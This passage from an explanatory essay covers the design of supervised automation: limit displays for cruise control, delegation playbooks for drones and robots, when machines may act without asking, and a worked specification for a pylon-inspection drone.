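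Twenty-four people drove a simulator, either with or without the display. In heavy traffic, the car in front repeatedly braked too hard for the cruise control to keep its gap. Drivers without the display had five collisions, and drivers with it had none. Drivers without the display also took longer to brake as the failures became more severe, whereas those with it responded about equally fast regardless of severity. Five collisions is a small number, and the evidence would be weaker still if one or two drivers had most of them.

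The display also seemed to reduce workload. While driving, people listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them:

| Average time to answer | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with rain | 2.9 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Drives with heavy traffic | 3.2 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

The difference in traffic fell just short of statistical significance. Answers were equally accurate in both groups, so people with the display had not simply rushed. But the display showed no sign of helping more when cruise control was available than when people drove manually, so at least some of the relief probably came from making the gap easier to judge rather than the automation easier to monitor.

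The cruise control failed for a different reason in rain, when its radar could not detect the car in front. The yellow shape faded as the rain got heavier and froze whenever the radar failed. The display had no measurable effect on how drivers responded, partly because they mostly switched the cruise control off in the rain and so met few failures. Seppelt and Lee also suspect that the fading made the freezing harder to notice. A display that depends on the same sensor as the automation is least informative when that sensor fails.

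Seppelt and Lee suggest, perhaps rightly, that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but they compared their display with no display, not with a warning. Drivers in their study also experienced up to 44 failures in a 20-minute drive. On a real road, where the limit rarely matters, drivers might rely on the system more and so benefit more from the display, as Seppelt and Lee expect, but they might also stop looking at it.

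Sometimes a system cannot calculate its limit but can detect that it is less certain than usual. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, by Beller and colleagues, reports a simulator test of a symbol that shows this uncertainty. People did other tasks while a highly automated car drove. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation and of the fact that the automation could fail.

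People still trusted the car more when it had the symbol. In complacency research, people who trust a system more usually check it less, but here the symbol may have helped them decide when to check. The symbol can help only if the system can detect when it is uncertain. If the system misreads the road with high confidence, no symbol appears, and the driver has more reason to look away than if the car had no symbol at all.

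### Delegating with a playbook

Supervisors can also set some of the limits themselves. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman based their approach on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play in a few words because the players already know what it involves. Miller and Parasuraman argue that a supervisor and a machine similarly need a shared model of the work, with each task broken down into smaller ones. The supervisor can then give a brief order or spell out the details.

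Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways to delegate. The examples here are for a drone that photographs electricity pylons:

| What the supervisor gives | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get a clear photograph of every insulator | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Visit pylons 1 to 5 in order and photograph each | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
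| A constraint | Do not fly over the road | Comply, or report that it cannot |
| A stipulation | Land at the northern site | Comply, or report that it cannot |
| A policy | Clear photographs matter more than a quick flight | Make choices that fit these priorities |

The form of the order affects what the supervisor has to watch. A supervisor who gives the drone a goal may need to check how it pursues that goal. If the order is a plan, the supervisor needs to check whether the plan is working, because the drone will follow it even when fog obscures the five pylons it was told to photograph. Constraints can make it safer to give only a goal by ruling out the methods that would worry the supervisor most.

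Miller describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator could make as few as five selections, such as the type of mission, the target and the home base, and have the computer complete a plan for several aircraft. The operator could also specify details such as the height of the take-off. The computer reported when orders were impossible, for example because the targets were too far away for the fuel on board.

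*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple playbook. People commanded up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could order whole plays, steer robots from point to point, or do both.

In the first experiment, the playbook helped people win more often and faster against an opponent who switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could combine plays with manual steering, but they rated their workload slightly higher. The third compared eight versions of the interface, and the flexible versions gave better results with four robots but not with eight robots.

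Choosing how to delegate is itself work, and people supervising eight robots may not have had time for it. Suppose it takes a minute to give a robot detailed orders, and the detail saves ten seconds of checking each time the robot does the task. The supervisor recovers that minute after six repetitions. Detailed orders therefore suit routine jobs better than a fast game in which the situation keeps changing.

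Supervisors who delegate a task can also specify how much authority the automation has at each step. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven grades, from no authority to full authority with no duty to report. An aircraft might need approval to take off, have full authority to fly to its target, and be allowed only to recommend how to photograph it. This lets supervisors keep the decisions they care about, but they have to remember which grade applies to which step.

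In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe an experiment in which people assigned new tasks to several simulated aircraft and then changed the aircraft's routes. They finished sooner when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. People also did better with similar levels in a second experiment with more demanding work, and Ruff and Calhoun saw signs of mode errors. A designer who tailors authority to every step may therefore cause the kind of mode confusion found in modern cockpits. It is probably better to use few levels of authority and to give neighbouring steps the same one.

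### Who may move the boundary

A fixed boundary would be impractical in many jobs. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of pilots who steer and control altitude themselves at take-off, often hand both tasks to the automation while cruising, and may take one back for landing. In adaptable automation, the person decides when to move the boundary, while in adaptive automation the system decides, using criteria such as the person's workload or performance or a change in the surroundings.

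A person who moves the boundary knows that it has moved, although they may later forget, as Degani forgot his cruise control. But a supervisor who most needs help may be too busy to ask for it. An adaptive system can step in without being asked, but the supervisor then has to notice and understand the change.

The capture-the-flag experiments support adaptable automation, at least with a few robots. The evidence for adaptive automation is harder to interpret. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, suspected that the benefits in earlier work might have come from the change itself, because a change attracts attention. One group in their study used automation that changed with the group's performance, and another used automation that changed after set periods. The two groups performed about equally well.

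That result does not support the idea that the system helped by recognising when people were struggling, but it does not rule it out either. The automation changed significantly more often in the first group, and frequent changes may have cancelled out a benefit. Ruff and colleagues recommend a "yoked" experiment, in which each person in one group gets the same changes at the same moments as a partner in the other, regardless of their own performance.

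In Gao and colleagues' experiment on searching for disaster victims, performance was worse when the computer forced operators to switch robots than when it suggested switching. Suggestions seem a sensible compromise when there is time to consider them, though too many could cause the same fatigue as approval prompts. None of these experiments directly compared having a person control a boundary with having the system control the same one, so they don't show which is better.

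#### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki argues that the machine should sometimes be able to act without permission, and gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground warning sounded, the pilots immediately tried to climb. But they had extended the speed brake earlier to descend, and did not retract it. Inagaki believes an automatic system could have prevented the crash by retracting the brake when the pilots applied maximum thrust. A pilot is unlikely to want both at once, so the machine would have been carrying out the pilots' latest intention.

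This conflicts with the principle that people must keep final authority over automation. Inagaki thinks argument alone cannot resolve the conflict, and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments. A very simple model shows what they would need to measure. Let *p* be the chance that an emergency is real when the system detects one, and *q* the chance that the person would deal with it in time. Let *M* be the cost of a missed emergency and *F* the cost of a needless intervention. If the machine always succeeds when it acts, it should act without asking when

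*p*(1 − *q*)*M* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

Suppose half the alarms are real and the person would handle 80 per cent of the real emergencies. Suppose also that a missed emergency causes a loss of 100 and a needless intervention causes a loss of 5. The average loss per alarm is then 10 if the decision is left to the person and 2.5 if the machine acts on every alarm. With the other figures unchanged, the person should keep control only if a needless intervention causes a loss of more than 20.

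The main objection to machine-initiated control is that it adds surprises, which can make *F* much larger than it looks. A pilot who does not understand why the aircraft moved may fight it, and even one who does understand has to be ready for such interventions on every flight. The 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous this kind of authority can be.

Retracting a speed brake would be less risky because the system would act only when two of the pilots' own settings contradict each other, and the pilots could easily undo it. Inagaki's argument is therefore convincing for narrow actions with a dependable trigger, when waiting for a person would take too long. It is much weaker for a system that takes over the whole aircraft because a sensor suggests that the pilot has made a mistake.

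### Observable, predictable and directable

In coactive design, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues look for three properties in people and machines that work together. A party is observable if the others can see its state and what it is doing, predictable if they can anticipate what it will do next, and directable if they can change what it does.

Checking each property separately can help a designer choose the right fix. The automation at Bangalore was at least partly observable and directable, but the exception for the altitude knob made it hard to predict, and a brighter mode label would not have solved that. MCAS was also directable, but pilots who had never heard of it could not predict it.

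The machine also has to be able to observe what the person does. When a person returns control to a robot, for example, the robot needs information about what the person moved. The person could record every change, but that would add to their work. Sensors could detect the changes instead, but they would make the robot cost more.

Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people mental effort if they must know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that what the machine communicates should depend on what the supervisor delegated. For example, a machine ordered to follow a particular route could report only departures from it, while one given only a destination would need to show the route it had chosen.

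Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* in which people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting people choose how much to see did not improve their accuracy compared with a fixed setting. These results support giving operators more information, but designers can reasonably decide how much to show so that operators have one less setting to manage.

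Missing explanations can slow people down even when the automation performs most of the task. In one experiment Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer to plan aircraft routes with high automation because they were checking an imperfect aid. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that the interface needs to communicate the aid's reasons efficiently.

The timing of alerts matters as well. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire late in the take-off run, some aircraft hold back the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. This lets the pilots get the aircraft safely off the ground first.

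### Responsibility that a supervisor can meet

A clear display is of little use if the person monitoring it has no time to act. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, creating an illusion of control.

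Designers can count mismatches between authority and responsibility, but the count does not show whether the responsible person can cope. For that they also need Pritchett's test of whether there is enough time to respond:

time before harm ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to take over + time for the action to work.

The time a system takes to respond to a correction is easy to forget, but it mattered at Bangalore, where the engines were slow to reach full power. How soon a person notices a problem depends on how often they look.

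If a person has too little time to intervene, a designer can slow the machine down, make it stop before it hands over control, or give the responsibility to someone who could have prevented the fault. Britain's law on self-driving cars takes the last approach.

Gaube and colleagues' framework also divides oversight according to what each person can observe. A radiologist can correct an AI system's mistake in one patient's report. A gradual loss of accuracy may show up only across many patients, so the system's developers are better placed to watch for it. A radiologist held responsible for both would lack the information to judge whether accuracy was declining.

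Dividing responsibility has drawbacks. Each person may assume that another is watching, so someone has to write down who watches for what. A manufacturer that accepts responsibility for a machine will want proof that it is safe, and may restrict what it can do. That could make the machine less useful, but the old arrangement may have seemed more useful only because a supervisor was held responsible for a risk that nobody could manage.

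### A specification for an inspection drone

Suppose an electricity company uses a drone to photograph the insulators on five pylons. The furthest pylon is 1,200 metres from the landing site, where a supervisor watches the flight on a screen. The company might write the following specification. The figures are invented, and a real company would also have to comply with aviation law.

| Part | Specification |
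|---|---|
| Permitted acts | The drone may fly the approved route, photograph the five pylons and retake blurred photographs. It needs approval to take off or to visit any other pylon. |
| Limits | The drone stays at least 8 metres from pylons and wires, and does not fly in winds above 8 metres per second. It starts for home when the battery has six minutes of flying time left. The supervisor moves it away if anyone is about to walk beneath it. |
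| Announcements | The screen always shows who is in control, what the drone will do next and how close it is to each limit. A sound means that the supervisor must act. |
| Handover time | The drone backs away from the pylon and hovers, then gives the supervisor 20 seconds to take over. |
| Fallback | If nobody takes over, or the radio link fails, the drone climbs clear of the wires and flies home by the approved route. |
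| Emergency authority | If the supervisor is steering and is about to hit a pylon, the drone stops and announces that it has done so. |
| Accountable person | A named supervisor answers for the launch, for keeping people clear and for responding to handovers. The chief engineer answers for the limits, and the manufacturer for whether the drone keeps to them. |

The handover time should be based on trials. If supervisors took up to 15 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the controls, 20 seconds would leave a small margin. Near the pylons the drone flies at two metres per second and would travel 40 metres in that time if it kept going, so it has to back away and hover first.

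The specification has the drone either act freely or wait for approval during routine work, so the supervisor has little to remember. The drone's emergency authority is limited to stopping, and the supervisor can then steer it in any other direction.

#### What the supervisor must still watch

The supervisor no longer has to follow the route or judge each photograph during the flight, because someone can check them after landing. But if the drone's estimate of its position is wrong, the distances on the screen will be wrong too, just as the cruise control display froze when the radar failed. Unless the drone has a second, independent sensor, the supervisor must occasionally compare the distances with the camera view.

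Watching for people takes far more attention. Suppose the downward camera shows the ground for 30 metres around the point beneath the drone. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover that distance in 20 seconds. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to react and move the drone away, then

longest safe time between looks = 20 − 10 = 10 seconds.

The supervisor therefore has to look at the camera feed at least every ten seconds throughout the flight, and could hardly supervise a second drone at another site. One sentence in the specification creates most of this monitoring load. The company could remove much of the load by closing the footpath or posting a lookout. It could also add software that detects people, but someone would then have to find out how many people the software misses.

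#### Where the boundary is brittle

The six-minute battery limit is precise and easy to remember, but it is safe only in some winds. The drone flies home at ten metres per second through the air, so from the furthest pylon

time home in seconds = 1,200 / (10 − headwind).

| Headwind (metres per second) | Time home | With one minute to land |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
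| 6 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

In a headwind of eight metres per second, a drone at the furthest pylon could stay within both the wind and battery limits and still run out of charge on the way home. Pritchett's example of the small electric aircraft raises the same problem.

The company could raise the limit to 11 minutes, which would be as easy to remember but would waste up to eight minutes of flying time on a calm day. The drone could instead calculate the limit from the wind and its distance from home. That would suit the conditions better, but the limit would change throughout the flight, so the supervisor would have to rely on the screen to know when the drone would turn back.

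Some cases do not fit a numerical limit. If a helicopter flies low along the line, the safest escape may take the drone within eight metres of a wire. The company could handle such cases by ranking its priorities, with people's safety first, the power line second and the drone third. The drone could then pass close to a wire to avoid a helicopter, but not to get a better photograph. A rule that allowed close passes "when necessary" would leave the supervisor unsure what else counts as necessary.

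A ranking covers situations that nobody listed in advance, but the supervisor cannot predict exactly what the drone will do in them. The specification could reduce the extra monitoring this creates by requiring the drone to report immediately when it crosses a limit and get approval before resuming the inspection.
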